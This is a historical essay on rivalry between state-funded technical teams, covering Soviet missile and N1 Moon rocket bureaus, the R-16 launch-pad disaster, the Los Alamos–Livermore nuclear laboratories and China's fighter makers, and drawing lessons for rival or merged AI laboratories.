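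Ignatyev traces the misses to violent lengthwise vibration in the last seconds of the first stage's burn. The factory had tried to improve a damper meant to prevent this vibration. When the damper failed, the shaking briefly disconnected a cable between the stages and disrupted the guidance system. Chelomei had blamed that system and wanted it rebuilt on every missile. Ignatyev has a motive to clear the guidance system, since a Kharkiv bureau had designed it. The party censured the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, retired his deputy for armaments and considered punishing Chelomei too.

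The damper fault looks more like a result of poor factory control than of racing between the bureaus. The UR-100N had made 25 test flights, and nobody has shown that its builders skipped a test that would have exposed the fault. They were certainly in a hurry, as the first missiles went on combat duty in April 1975, six months before flight testing ended. But the United States had been deploying multiple-warhead missiles for years, and once the Soviet leaders had approved both designs, neither bureau needed to beat the other to avoid cancellation. Brezhnev's refusal to choose between them may have made the contest more expensive but less dangerous.

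### Who controlled whom

Siddiqi sees this competition for state contracts, which went back to the 1930s, as a disguised market that the state used to reduce the risk of failure, not to encourage innovation. The comparison with a market works well for the early stages of a program, when bureaus were bidding for approval, but less well for what happened to the losers. A company that loses its main product may go bankrupt, but Chelomei still had a large bureau with work to do after losing a missile, a spacecraft and a patron in little more than a year.

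On this view, weak officials faced designers with famous names and powerful friends. Barry (1996), in *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy*, concludes almost the opposite. He accepts that Korolev played a central part in starting the manned space program, but finds that the leadership systematically restricted the chief designers' influence after 1960. A handful of party leaders controlled the program throughout the decade and used it for their own political purposes at home and abroad.

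Several episodes in the missile program support Barry. The ministry overruled Korolev on the R-9, Khrushchev cancelled the UR-200, Kosygin sent Chelomei back to his minister, and the 1966 decree limited private approaches to the leaders. But Barry writes about manned spaceflight, which the armed forces mostly regarded as a distraction. A leader who cancelled an ICBM rather than a spacecraft risked annoying the marshals who wanted it and the ministers whose factories would build it, as well as the designer.

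Podvig offers a third view, in which neither side was fully in control. He attributes the Soviet missile build-up mainly to the inertia of the military industry and the lack of any mechanism to contain it. This fits the events of 1969 better than the view that designers dictated to the state, since Chelomei had to accept most of his opponent's ideas to keep his contract. The leaders could tell him what kind of missile to build, and they could have refused to let him build one at all. The 1966 decree regulated how designers approached the leaders, but it provided no way to settle a disagreement among the leaders' senior colleagues.

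## Divided resources: the Soviet Moon program and the N1 rocket

Soviet leaders appointed a commission to decide which propellants the N1 Moon rocket would burn. It met for two weeks in July 1962 and ruled unanimously for Korolev and against Glushko. Glushko, who ran the country's most experienced engine bureau, then refused to build the engines. Over the next five years he tried repeatedly to reverse the ruling or replace the rocket.

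### The choice of propellants

A rocket carries a fuel and an oxidiser, the substance that lets the fuel burn. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen. Neither is toxic, and together they give a lot of thrust for each ton burned. But oxygen boils at −183 °C, so it needs insulated tanks and constantly evaporates. Glushko wanted to burn UDMH, a form of hydrazine, with nitrogen tetroxide. Both can be stored at close to room temperature, so a rocket can stand fuelled for long periods. They also ignite on contact, so the engine needs no ignition system, but they are highly toxic and less efficient.

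Small differences in efficiency matter a great deal in a rocket. If the exhaust leaves at speed c, and the rocket weighs m₀ with full tanks and m₁ with empty ones, it gains a speed of

v = c·ln(m₀/m₁)

if one ignores gravity and air resistance. Suppose v has to be three times c. The rocket must then weigh 20 times as much at launch as it does with empty tanks. If its exhaust is 5 per cent slower, it must weigh 23.5 times as much, so it needs to be 17 per cent heavier at launch to carry the same load.

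The two designers could not agree even on what the propellants cost. *Fighting Each Other* gives their figures, in rubles per ton:

| | Glushko | Korolev |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid oxygen | 41 | 110 |
| Kerosene | 39 | 80 |
| Nitrogen tetroxide | 55 | 181 |
| UDMH | 1,800 | 2,143 |

Glushko said Korolev's price for oxygen left out the equipment to keep it cold, which would make oxygen several times more expensive. Korolev replied that his R-9 missile already had such equipment, and that nitrogen tetroxide would need heating in winter at the launch site in Kazakhstan.

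Glushko's best argument was his bureau's experience with large oxygen engines. In the early 1950s it had tried to build one with a single combustion chamber, and one model after another had exploded on the test stand because the propellants burned unevenly. Korolev answered that Kuznetsov was developing a different type. Many rocket engines burn some propellant separately to drive their pumps and then discard the exhaust. Kuznetsov's engine would feed that exhaust into the main chamber, which would waste less propellant and, Korolev claimed, prevent the uneven burning. American engineers had avoided this design because they thought it too difficult.

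Both men also cited American practice. Glushko pointed out that the Titan missile was changing to storable propellants, while Korolev claimed that 95 per cent of American work on rocket engines used liquid oxygen. Each picked examples that suited his argument. Storable propellants are more useful in a missile, which has to wait for an order to launch, than in a Moon rocket.

Keldysh's commission chose oxygen and kerosene because they were more efficient, cheaper and safer. This seems to have been the right choice for a Moon rocket. Glushko himself proposed large rockets with oxygen and kerosene engines after he took over Korolev's old organisation in 1974. The riskier part of the decision was to rely on an advanced engine from a bureau that had never flown a rocket engine.

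### How the loser kept going

Khrushchev invited Korolev and Glushko and their wives to his country house to make peace, but the two men remained enemies. Senior officers and other designers also failed to change Glushko's mind. The armed forces depended on his missile engines, which probably explains why nobody dismissed him.

Glushko had prepared for defeat by offering the same engines to Yangel for a competing heavy rocket in April 1961, without telling Korolev. A year later he also promoted another Yangel design, the R-56. In 1964 Keldysh told Glushko that the arguments over propellants were "just a waste of time". Glushko still asked for a new study of the N1 with his own engines, but the missile industry's main research institute rejected the idea in July 1965. He then joined Chelomei in proposing the UR-700.

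Kuznetsov struggled to test his engines. Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the country's main test site, and the state built facilities for Kuznetsov late and on a small scale. His engines were due in January 1965, but in March 1966 officials were still meeting about the delay. Military priorities were partly to blame, since missile work would have filled the test stands even if Korolev and Glushko had been friends. But if Glushko had been willing to help, he could have contributed engineers who already knew how to develop large rocket engines. A merged AI project could have a similar problem if a team whose approach was rejected kept the computers and specialists that the chosen team needed.

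The N1's first stage would probably have had about as many engines without Glushko's refusal. The engines he offered in 1961 were about as powerful as Kuznetsov's, and his own argument for storable propellants assumed that 24 engines would fire together. The 1962 design also had 24, and Korolev's engineers raised the number to 30 when the rocket had to lift 95 tons into orbit instead of 75. Glushko later began work on a storable-propellant engine with a thrust of 640 tons, about four times that of Kuznetsov's, but Korolev rejected it for the N1.

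The number of engines did make the rocket more dangerous. If each engine independently has a chance p of exploding, the chance that at least one of n engines explodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, this comes to 26 per cent for 30 engines, 21 per cent for 24, and 5 per cent for the five engines on the first stage of the Saturn V.

### Two programs for one destination

The N1 had no firm mission for its first four years. In August 1964, a decree assigned the Moon landing to Korolev and the flight around the Moon to Chelomei, and set the landing for 1967 or 1968, as Erickson recounts in *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race*.

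In the summer of 1965 Korolev proposed using the N1 and a smaller rocket made from its upper stages for both missions. He wanted to keep control of human spaceflight, but sharing one family of rockets also made sense. When government inspectors visited that September, Chelomei's engineers showed them wooden models of his spacecraft and its upper stage, while Korolev's had at least ten metal models of the Soyuz, the craft he wanted to adapt.

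The October 1965 decree ended the duplication of spacecraft, but the flight around the Moon remained a separate program, launched on Chelomei's rocket. The leadership wanted a success by the Revolution's anniversary in November 1967, and a landing was not achievable by then. The extra program was only partly wasteful because its flights would test an upper stage that the N1 also needed.

Korolev's bureau now had to develop the N1, the landing craft, the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon and the Soyuz for missions in Earth orbit. It was 51 million rubles short in 1965, and the gap grew the next year. In 1966 its leaders considered giving the landing craft to another organisation. The flight around the Moon lost much of its value in December 1968, when three Americans orbited the Moon in Apollo 8. According to Erickson, the program had made eleven launches and spent billions of rubles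 by 1970 without carrying a crew. That cost is hard to verify, and it looks high because the usual figure for the whole landing project is 4.5 billion rubles.

Loyalty could do as much harm as rivalry. For the flight around the Moon, Korolev chose a guidance system by Nikolai Pilyugin, an old ally, over a lighter one by a specialist in his own bureau. His engineers had warned him that Pilyugin's system would delay the spacecraft by two or three years.

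### The UR-700

Chelomei's proposed Moon rocket would have weighed 4,820 tons at launch, compared with 2,750 for the N1. It would have sent a spacecraft directly to the Moon's surface and back without docking, and landed two cosmonauts instead of one. Chelomei asked the government to move the N1's subcontractors to his project.

In November 1966 another commission under Keldysh declined to recommend serious work on the UR-700. Glushko's engine, designed for 640 tons of thrust, had not yet run on a test stand, nobody had solved the problem of launch noise, and the rocket would have carried enormous quantities of toxic propellant. The decree of November 1967 revived the project anyway, with a landing planned for 1972 or 1973, but the government abandoned it in 1968.

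The UR-700 probably took little money directly from the N1, because it never got beyond design. The diversion of talent hurt the N1 more. While Kuznetsov was struggling with his first large rocket engines, Glushko's bureau was developing the country's most powerful engine for the UR-700. The revival of the UR-700 project also gave the N1's suppliers less reason to prioritize the N1, because it suggested that the leadership might still change its mind.

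### Four launches and a missing test stand

The N1 made four flights, all without a crew. An automatic system monitored the first-stage engines and could shut them down if something went wrong. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether firing the complete first stage on the ground would have revealed the fault.

| Launch | What went wrong | Would a ground firing have revealed it? |
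|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | Vibration caused a leak and a fire near the engines, and the control system shut them all down | Probably |
| 3 July 1969 | An oxygen pump exploded at liftoff, probably after sucking in debris, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad | Possibly |
| 27 June 1971 | The engines' exhaust streams interacted and made the rocket roll out of control | Probably not |
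| 23 November 1972 | An explosion followed the planned shutdown of the six central engines, shortly before the first stage was due to separate | Probably |

A ground test would not have reproduced the third N1's roll, because a test stand holds the rocket still. Kuznetsov's side blamed the fourth failure on a pressure surge that burst the propellant pipes, while Mishin's side blamed an engine. Both sides could have learned something from shutting down the central engines in a ground test before the flight.

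Erickson dates the decision to skip such firings to 1963 and also blames a lack of time and money. The Soviet Union had no test stand large enough. American engineers did far more ground testing. While developing Apollo's lunar lander, they recorded 14,247 test failures or anomalies and explained all but 22.

Haste certainly contributed to the decision not to build a test stand, because the N1's builders wanted it to fly soon after the Saturn V. But lack of money seems the better explanation. The N1 first flew in 1969, about six years after the decision, so there would have been time to build a stand if the government had paid for one. Habit may also have made the decision easier. Soviet rocket engineers often looked for faults by launching rockets, a practice Erickson traces to the artillery officers who ran the early missile program.

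Rivalry inside the Soviet Union could have only indirectly affected the decision to skip the test. No other bureau had a Moon rocket near completion in 1963, so Korolev had no domestic competitor to beat by skipping it. However, Khrushchev was giving Chelomei large resources at the time, which by Erickson's account left Korolev's programs short of resources and even halted the N1 temporarily. If so, rivalry helped to remove a safeguard by dividing the budget. This does not fit the definition of racing, because nobody gave up the test to get ahead of Chelomei.

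Elsewhere in the Moon program, haste also seems to have come mainly from competition with the United States. Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967 on the first crewed Soyuz, which flew after three uncrewed missions had failed. The Soviet Union had not sent anyone into space for two years, during which the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. After Komarov's death the leaders were more careful. In 1968 they planned three or four more automatic flights around the Moon before risking a crew, and they stayed cautious even as Apollo 8 approached.

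### Why the Soviet Union lost

Spending is the most obvious difference between the two programs, but the estimates are far apart. Erickson gives these:

| | Soviet landing program | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqi's estimate of Soviet cost | $12–13.5 billion | About twice as much |
| Charles Sheldon's estimate, based on the size of the Soviet economy | $49 billion | $20 billion |
| People employed at the peak | 500,000 | 417,000 |

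Sheldon, an analyst at the Library of Congress, seems to have been measuring the burden on a smaller economy, while Siddiqi's figure is closer to a measure of the resources the program received. Both could be roughly right if the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its economy on a smaller program. Khrushchev's son Sergei thought the true cost was still unclear decades later.

The late start may have been enough to decide the race. President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing in May 1961, and Apollo 11 landed eight years and two months later. A Soviet program that moved equally fast from August 1964 would have landed in October 1972. Even if the decree had come two years earlier, the landing would have been in October 1970, more than a year after Apollo 11. This calculation slightly understates Soviet progress, because work on the N1 began in 1960. But the landing craft also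 needed years of development, and the government did not settle on the craft's subcontractors until 1966.

The Moon program had already lost years when Korolev died in January 1966, so his death explains less of its failure than the timing suggests. By then the leaders had chosen the engines, given up the test stand, divided the lunar missions and delayed the landing decree. His successor, Mishin, was a poor manager and even less capable as a politician. Korolev could not have made up the lost years, but he might have done more than Mishin to resist the UR-700. Days before he died, he drafted a letter opposing funding for it, but the letter never reached the minister.

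The armed forces had been indifferent to the N1 from the beginning and never issued a requirement for it. In January 1965 the defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, said that the country could not afford such rockets and would not build them. His successor, Marshal Grechko, refused to provide money or staff. This indifference made the budget shortage worse. It also made Glushko's refusal easier, because the military was his best customer and wanted storable propellants.

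Siddiqi puts more weight on the quarrel between the designers. He argues in *Fighting Each Other* that the 1962 ruling split the space program into two camps, and that the turn to Kuznetsov's innovative engines doomed the N1. The evidence for the split is strong, but "doomed" overstates the effect on the rocket. Kuznetsov's engineers kept improving their engines after the program ended, and in 2013 two that had been in storage for almost 40 years powered the American Antares rocket. Another exploded on an Antares in October 2014, so the design had problems but was not hopeless. In the late 1960s, Kuznetsov was limited more by a lack of time and test stands than by a lack of ability.

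In the passages of his memoirs that Erickson quotes, Boris Chertok, a senior engineer in Korolev's bureau, describes a broad weakness rather than blaming Glushko. The first Soyuz craft carried so many separate radio systems that they needed twenty antennas, and the American control centres seemed to him like a fantasy. He also admits "unjustified redundancy", though he is writing about missiles. Mishin objected to how the state ran its competitions, not to competition itself. He blamed monopoly, secrecy and nepotism, and wanted "broad, open competition in projects for a unified technical task", followed by an open choice of winner.

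Erickson concludes that the American system managed large projects better. Companies competed for contracts, and NASA then supervised the winners, set common standards and enforced deadlines. The Soviet program had no comparable body, and late in the effort some contractors did not know that they were supposed to deliver parts. This difference explains why competition did less damage in Apollo. But the argument relies heavily on Siddiqi's earlier history, so it adds little independent evidence. It also relies heavily on interviews with Joseph Gavin, who directed the development of Apollo's landing craft and had reason to think well of the American system. Erickson also has to explain how the same Soviet system launched the first satellite and the first person into orbit. Erickson answers that those early launches used an adapted missile, whereas a landing required new electronics, engines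 and test facilities, and much closer coordination.

### How much to blame on rivalry

The Soviet Union would probably have lost the race to the Moon even without internal rivalry. A united program would have had to match Apollo's pace from 1961 onwards with about half of Apollo's money, and Soviet leaders did not want a landing enough to pay for that. The program would also have faced the same indifference from the armed forces and used the same heavy electronics.

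Rivalry did more to prevent a later Soviet landing. It deprived the N1 of the country's best engine bureau, gave Korolev's bureau a second lunar program to build for, and kept rejected ideas under review for years. A reasonable guess is that this delayed the N1 by a year or two and used up some of the money that might have bought a test stand. With that time and money, engineers might have corrected the faults behind the first two explosions before the Americans landed, but the rocket would still have barely lifted enough for one cosmonaut to walk on the Moon.

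## Rivalry, testing and safety: the R-16 disaster and the two American nuclear laboratories

Rivalry inside a state may also make teams careless about safety. The N1's delays do not show whether it does, but an earlier Soviet accident is a more direct test. The R-16 was an intercontinental missile from Mikhail Yangel's bureau that competed with Korolev's R-9. It exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur on 24 October 1960, shortly before its planned first flight.

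### Repairs on a fuelled rocket

The Soviet Union badly needed a new ICBM. Korolev's R-7 had disappointed as a weapon, Siddiqi writes, yet Khrushchev had just boasted at the United Nations that his country was turning out strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". Yangel agreed to deliver the first R-16 to the launch site in September, and it reached the pad on 21 October, according to Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster*. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin chaired the State Commission that supervised the tests and also commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, which would operate the missile.

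The commission planned a launch for 23 October but postponed it by a day after a large propellant leak. It then ordered engineers to make the repairs without draining the tanks. This was extremely dangerous, because the R-16's propellants were toxic and ignited on contact with each other. They worked through the night. Half an hour before the new launch time, about 200 people were still near the pad. When someone suggested that Nedelin leave, he reportedly replied, "What's there to be afraid of? Am I not an officer?"

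Then the second-stage engine fired and ignited the propellants in the first stage beneath it. The control system had sent a false command, and it had no circuit to stop such commands from reaching the second stage. Nedelin died, and so did Boris Konoplev, whose bureau had designed the control system. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Siddiqi gives 126 and notes that other reports range from 92 to 165, while The Space Review gives 60 to 150. The lowest of these figures must be wrong, because officials had identified 74 of the dead within four days. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that the Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and that the Soviet press did not report the truth until 1989. Khrushchev's memoirs place the explosion among tests of Korolev's R-7, according to Time's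 *On Soviet Missile Development*, so even participants' accounts are unreliable on the details.

### Who was in a hurry

Pressure from the leadership is the easiest to document. Nedelin and Yangel both hoped to please Khrushchev with a successful launch before the anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November, two weeks away. The American threat mattered too. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) describes the R-16 as the Soviet answer to the Atlas, which the US Air Force had declared operational a year earlier.

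The evidence that Yangel was hurrying to beat Korolev is much weaker. The two bureaus were certainly competing to build the next generation of ICBMs, but the claim that the rush came from a wish to show up Korolev and his R-9 is from *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, an anonymous post on a rocketry forum. The same post says that the R-16 was well ahead of schedule, with flight tests not due until July 1961. Chertok, of Korolev's bureau, also thought the work was ahead of schedule. The R-9 was still under development, so Yangel had little reason to fear that he would lose the contract over a delay of a few days.

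The forum post also claims that infighting among Soviet rocket engineers kept Yangel from hiring the best designer for the missile's electrical system. If so, rivalry may have weakened the system that failed, even though nobody was racing at the time. An anonymous post is not enough to establish this.

The State Commission decided to repair the rocket while it was fuelled. The commission's chairman was the missile's future user and the most senior officer present, so the failure lay more with the principal's own representative than with a team trying to escape supervision. The chairman had the authority to stop the work but was in a hurry, and merging the rival bureaus would not have changed that.

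Korolev's bureau was under similar pressure that autumn to put a person into orbit before the United States launched an astronaut in Project Mercury. In September 1960 the program's leaders set a target of December. Nedelin also chaired the State Commission for this program. But on 7 September Korolev and the other chief designers signed a document listing backups for every major system of the Vostok spacecraft and plans for every failure they could foresee. They wrote that the missile industry's usual management practices were no longer adequate, because failure was unacceptable. Engineers had already proposed an escape system for the cosmonaut after a booster exploded in July and killed two dogs. Two more test flights went wrong in December, and Yuri Gagarin did not fly until April 1961.

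Racing a foreign rival therefore did not make every program equally careless, even under the same chairman. The designers seem to have been more careful when a cosmonaut's life depended on the rocket than when the launch crew was at risk. Their remark about the missile industry also suggests that low standards were normal there. This makes it harder to blame the R-16 disaster on any one rivalry.

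### Why the United States founded a second laboratory

The two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, are probably the closest precedent for rival AI laboratories under one government. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, funded both, and the University of California managed both. Unlike in a merger, the government created Livermore to compete with Los Alamos instead of taking over two existing rivals.

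In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, much earlier than Western experts expected. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller argued that the United States needed a second laboratory to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, according to a history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission resisted the idea at first but had changed its mind by spring 1952, and Livermore opened on 2 September.

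Washington Monthly cites historians who believe that competition between the laboratories gave the United States the hydrogen bomb sooner, but the dates make this doubtful. Los Alamos carried out the first successful test later in 1952, when Livermore was only a few months old. The campaign for a second laboratory might have spurred Los Alamos on before then, but the laboratory itself can hardly have done so. Newspapers wrongly credited Livermore with the test, which infuriated Los Alamos. Los Alamos scientists were gleeful when Livermore's first two tests failed the next year, according to Bartman (2023) in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, an article published by Los Alamos.

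The hostility lasted for decades. In the late 1980s a Livermore weapons scientist joked to an anthropologist, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity between the laboratories remained above zero even though they had the same owner.

### How Livermore won the Polaris warhead

In her mid-1990s doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis asked why two laboratories with essentially the same mission adopted different strategies. She found that their incentives depended on the armed services' demand for warheads, support for competition in Congress, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and Livermore's position as the "second lab". The rule against duplication matters most for safety. It saved money, but it also meant that Livermore could not win work by offering a slightly better version of what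 Los Alamos already made, so it specialised in warheads that were small for their explosive power.

Livermore's great opportunity came at Project Nobska, a Navy study of anti-submarine warfare held in Massachusetts in the summer of 1956. On 18 July Teller told the participants that a light one-megaton warhead would be feasible within five years. Someone asked whether the idea could help the Navy's missile program, which was planning to use a much heavier warhead. Teller answered, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" His promise of a lighter warhead allowed the Navy to leave the Jupiter program and build Polaris.

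Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* acknowledges that the warhead Teller promised was well beyond what anyone had proved possible. According to Bartman, it had to be less than a tenth the size of any comparable weapon. Harold Brown, who was responsible for part of the design, was less optimistic than Teller. But the promise had some technical basis. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, Livermore's director, Herbert York, had told the AEC a few days earlier that the laboratory was close to developing a small hydrogen bomb, based on two ideas that had done well in recent Nevada tests.

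The Defense Department and the AEC then studied whether the warhead was feasible. Livermore took part enthusiastically, while Los Alamos sent only token representatives. In August 1957 Livermore received the assignment, with the first missiles due in 1963. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, the secretary of defense brought the date forward to October 1960. The first submarine sailed with 16 armed missiles on 15 November 1960.

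### What went wrong with the W47

Livermore's warhead, the W47, later developed three faults. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) described them publicly in October that year. The nuclear material corroded in some warheads, and the Navy had to withdraw the worst affected. Livermore also changed the design because one component was vulnerable to the effects of a nuclear-armed missile defence.

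The most serious fault was in a safety device. A nuclear weapon is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation at one point of its chemical explosive cannot set off a nuclear explosion. Livermore had not made the W47 one-point safe by the end of 1958, when the United States stopped nuclear testing for almost three years. Without tests, its engineers could not develop a safer design, so they added a mechanical device that prevented a nuclear explosion until someone armed the weapon. Such devices already worked well in other weapons, but in the W47 the mechanism corroded. When inspectors examined a sample of warheads, many of the mechanisms would not finish arming.

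Miller and colleagues conclude that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds, and that the number was rising as the warheads aged. They do not give a percentage or say how many warheads the inspectors sampled. In May 1962 a submerged submarine had fired a Polaris missile across the Pacific, and its warhead exploded as planned, but one success could not rule out such a fault. If half the warheads had been duds, a single test would still have succeeded half the time, and the warheads had also had less time to corrode by then. Livermore eventually replaced the part that starts the nuclear explosion in every W47 with a design that was one-point safe without a mechanical device.

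The danger was therefore that the submarines' missiles would fail in a war, not that they would explode in port. The case does not fit the usual picture of a team that cuts safety to win, because Livermore had added the device to prevent accidents and its designers were confident that the weapon would still work.

### Whether competition caused the defects

Competition probably made Livermore's original promise bolder. An established laboratory with plenty of work might not have offered the Navy a warhead that nobody knew how to build, and a heavier weapon would have left more room for a safe design. But Livermore was not racing Los Alamos when it built the W47, because Los Alamos had shown little interest in the job and Livermore already had the assignment when the deadline was moved up. The deadline changed in response to the Soviet Union, and the government decided to ban testing.

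Los Alamos also made a serious mistake during the test ban. In 1959 two accidents with the chemical explosive it was using killed six people, so its designers switched the W52, an Army warhead, to a safer explosive. They were so confident in their calculations that they did not test the new version as soon as testing resumed in 1961. The warhead entered service in April 1962. When they did test it, it produced only a fraction of the expected yield. The mistake seems to have come more from overconfidence in untested calculations than from competition.

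The overall records of the two laboratories are also very similar, according to the case histories that Miller and colleagues compiled:

| Designs that entered service after 1958 | Livermore | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 16 | 25 |
| Needed further nuclear tests to find or solve a problem | 6 | 9 |
| Share of total | 38% | 36% |
| Needed work on one-point safety | 2 | 5 |
| Shared an unexpected ageing fault | 1 | 6 |

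If Livermore's need to be different had made it much more careless, its share should be noticeably higher. The comparison is crude because it ignores how serious each problem was and how many warheads it affected. Some tests also followed changes in military requirements rather than designers' mistakes. Both laboratories were competing, so the table cannot show how a single laboratory without a rival would have done.

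Miller and colleagues worked at Livermore and were arguing against further limits on nuclear testing, so they too had an interest in emphasising how often warheads failed. Ray Kidder, another Livermore physicist, examined 14 of the troubled designs in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, also from 1987. He concluded that high confidence in the existing weapons was justified and that the laboratories could rebuild them without nuclear tests. Kidder and his Livermore colleagues disagreed more about what the problems implied for the future than about what had gone wrong.

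### Finding each other's mistakes

Two laboratories can also make weapons safer, because each has the skill to understand the other's designs and a motive to look for faults. Teller said of a dispute in the 1970s, "The laboratories need each other to keep each other honest." No other organisation in the country could have checked their designs as well.

The evidence from the years of nuclear testing is weaker than his remark suggests. Miller and colleagues report that nuclear tests exposed the problem in three-quarters of the designs that needed further testing. Inspectors found the W47's corrosion during routine checks. Miller and colleagues do not credit the rival laboratory with discovering the fault in any of their case histories. The laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less thoroughly in those years, partly because each could check its designs with nuclear tests.

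A rival's review can also be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists examined the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, and advised the government not to build it, saying it was unsafe. They were mistaken, according to Washington Monthly, and Los Alamos took the verdict as an insult. The magazine does not say whether rivalry influenced their judgement, and officials at the time would have found it hard to tell. Still, a false alarm about a nuclear weapon usually does less harm than a missed fault, as long as someone can settle the argument.

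After the United States conducted its last nuclear test in 1992, the two laboratories began reviewing each other's work every year. Teams from each laboratory examine design problems at the other, and their advice contributes to the annual assessment of every weapon. By 2023, the two laboratories shared time on Livermore's Sierra supercomputer equally with a third, Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts. But Los Alamos and Livermore kept separate codes for simulating nuclear explosions so that they could compare results from different methods. Sharing expensive equipment while keeping judgement independent would also be sensible for two teams in a merged AI project.

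The laboratories still compete to design new warheads, and the government can influence how they compete. In 2007 the agency responsible for both laboratories chose between their proposals for a new warhead. Hafemeister writes in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* that Livermore offered the more cautious design, which had already been through nuclear tests, while Los Alamos offered a more creative one that had not. Livermore won, reversing the roles of 1956, when it had won with a bold promise. The government now cared less about weight and had ruled out testing the warhead before it entered service, so a cautious design was more likely to win.

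Keeping two laboratories is expensive, and critics have long questioned the need for both. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that economic pressure might force the government to move all the weapons work to one of them. Mello (2014), who campaigns against the laboratories' growth, told a federal commission that peer review was good but that the laboratories duplicated too much. A second laboratory that only reviewed designs could be much smaller than one that also developed its own, but it might not stay good at reviewing. Miller and colleagues argue that designers need years of practical experience to judge whether a weapon will work.

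### When a second team does not help

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, gives three reasons why adding backup units can make a system less safe. The same cause may disable all the units. People may shirk because they expect someone else to catch a problem. The people in charge may become overconfident and take greater risks because they have a backup.

Livermore and Los Alamos were fierce rivals, but their scientists had learned the same physics and made the same mistake about how weapons age. In the 1960s, an aged Livermore warhead, the W45, gave only half its expected yield in a test, and so did an aged Los Alamos bomb, the B43. Neither laboratory had expected radioactive decay inside the weapons to affect them so badly. The same problem affected five other Los Alamos designs.

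A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each laboratory misses a fault with probability q, independently of the other, except for a share c of faults that neither can see. The chance that both miss a fault is

c + (1 − c)q²

If two laboratories share no blind spots and each independently misses 20 per cent of faults, together they miss 4 per cent. If 10 per cent of faults fall in a shared blind spot and each laboratory independently misses 20 per cent of the rest, together they miss 13.6 per cent. Adding a third laboratory with the same blind spot only reduces this to 10.7 per cent. These values are illustrative, but they show why a new kind of test can be worth more than another team with the same training.

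Rivals seem less likely to shirk than friendly colleagues, since each rival gains by catching the other's mistakes. Shirking may become a greater risk as the laboratories cooperate more closely. Overconfidence is harder to measure, but Miller and colleagues describe the kind of argument that worries Sagan. Some people claimed that a fault in one type of warhead could never threaten the whole arsenal, because other types would fill the gap. Miller and colleagues replied that modern designs share explosives, detonators and security features, so one fault could disable many types at once. The laboratories have since become more dependent on each other. Livermore's newest warhead, the W87-1, will use detonators and plutonium cores from Los Alamos.

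## Competition arranged by the state: China's fighter designers and AI companies

The United States founded Livermore to give Los Alamos a rival. In July 1999 the Chinese government tried something similar with its whole aircraft industry. It split the state-owned Aviation Industries of China into two companies, AVIC I and AVIC II, so that they would compete, then merged them again in 2008. China's best-known aircraft rivalry, between the fighter makers in Chengdu and Shenyang, continued after both the split and the merger.

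From 2017 the government also picked private companies to lead particular fields of artificial intelligence. It had less control over that contest, because an AI company could find customers and investors without being picked.

### One aircraft company, then two, then one

Beijing justified the 1999 split as a way to foster competition. Tang Xiaoping, AVIC I's head of marketing and international cooperation, was not convinced, Jeziorski reported from Beijing for the trade publisher FlightGlobal. More than a year later, FlightGlobal found little evidence of progress. Both companies were still making deals with foreign manufacturers for better technology and working on upgrades to existing aircraft.

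The government also gave competitiveness as a reason for the reunion. According to the South China Morning Post, the single company would compete more effectively in building everything from helicopters to large airliners. Yuen Liben, an adviser to AVIC I, told the newspaper that the government should never have split the industry. He said Chinese technology still lagged behind the West's and the split had dispersed the industry's resources. RSIS (2012), a school of international studies in Singapore, says the main aim was to move away from the industry's old geographical divisions.

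Yuen thought the government had divided the industry too much. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Fusing Chinese Commercial and Military Aviation Industries*, a foreign executive argued instead that it had allowed too little competition. He agreed that the merger would simplify the industry, especially its military side, but thought the 1999 split had brought no significant economic benefit because it kept foreign competitors out. Both had an interest in their answers, since AVIC I stood to regain the other half of the industry and foreign companies wanted to sell in China. Nine years was also a short time to test the split, because a new fighter can take that long to enter service.

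Chengdu and Shenyang both belonged to AVIC I after the split, so the split could not have started their rivalry. They kept competing after the reunion because each still had its own designers, factory and proposals to sell, and the air force considered designs from both before choosing one. Merging two AI laboratories would probably do just as little to end their rivalry if the government then let their former staffs bid separately to build the next model.

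### Chengdu wins twice

Chengdu and Shenyang each have a design institute and an aircraft factory, an arrangement heavily influenced by the Soviet design bureaus. In *Avic's J-31 Fighter Is a Winner After All*, Perrett and Trimble describe Shenyang Aircraft as a well-resourced but frustrated state company that had lost two air force competitions in a row. Chengdu won them with the J-10, a single-engine fighter, and the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. Shenyang had proposed a larger aircraft than the J-20, but the air force backed Chengdu in 2008. The J-20 first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017.

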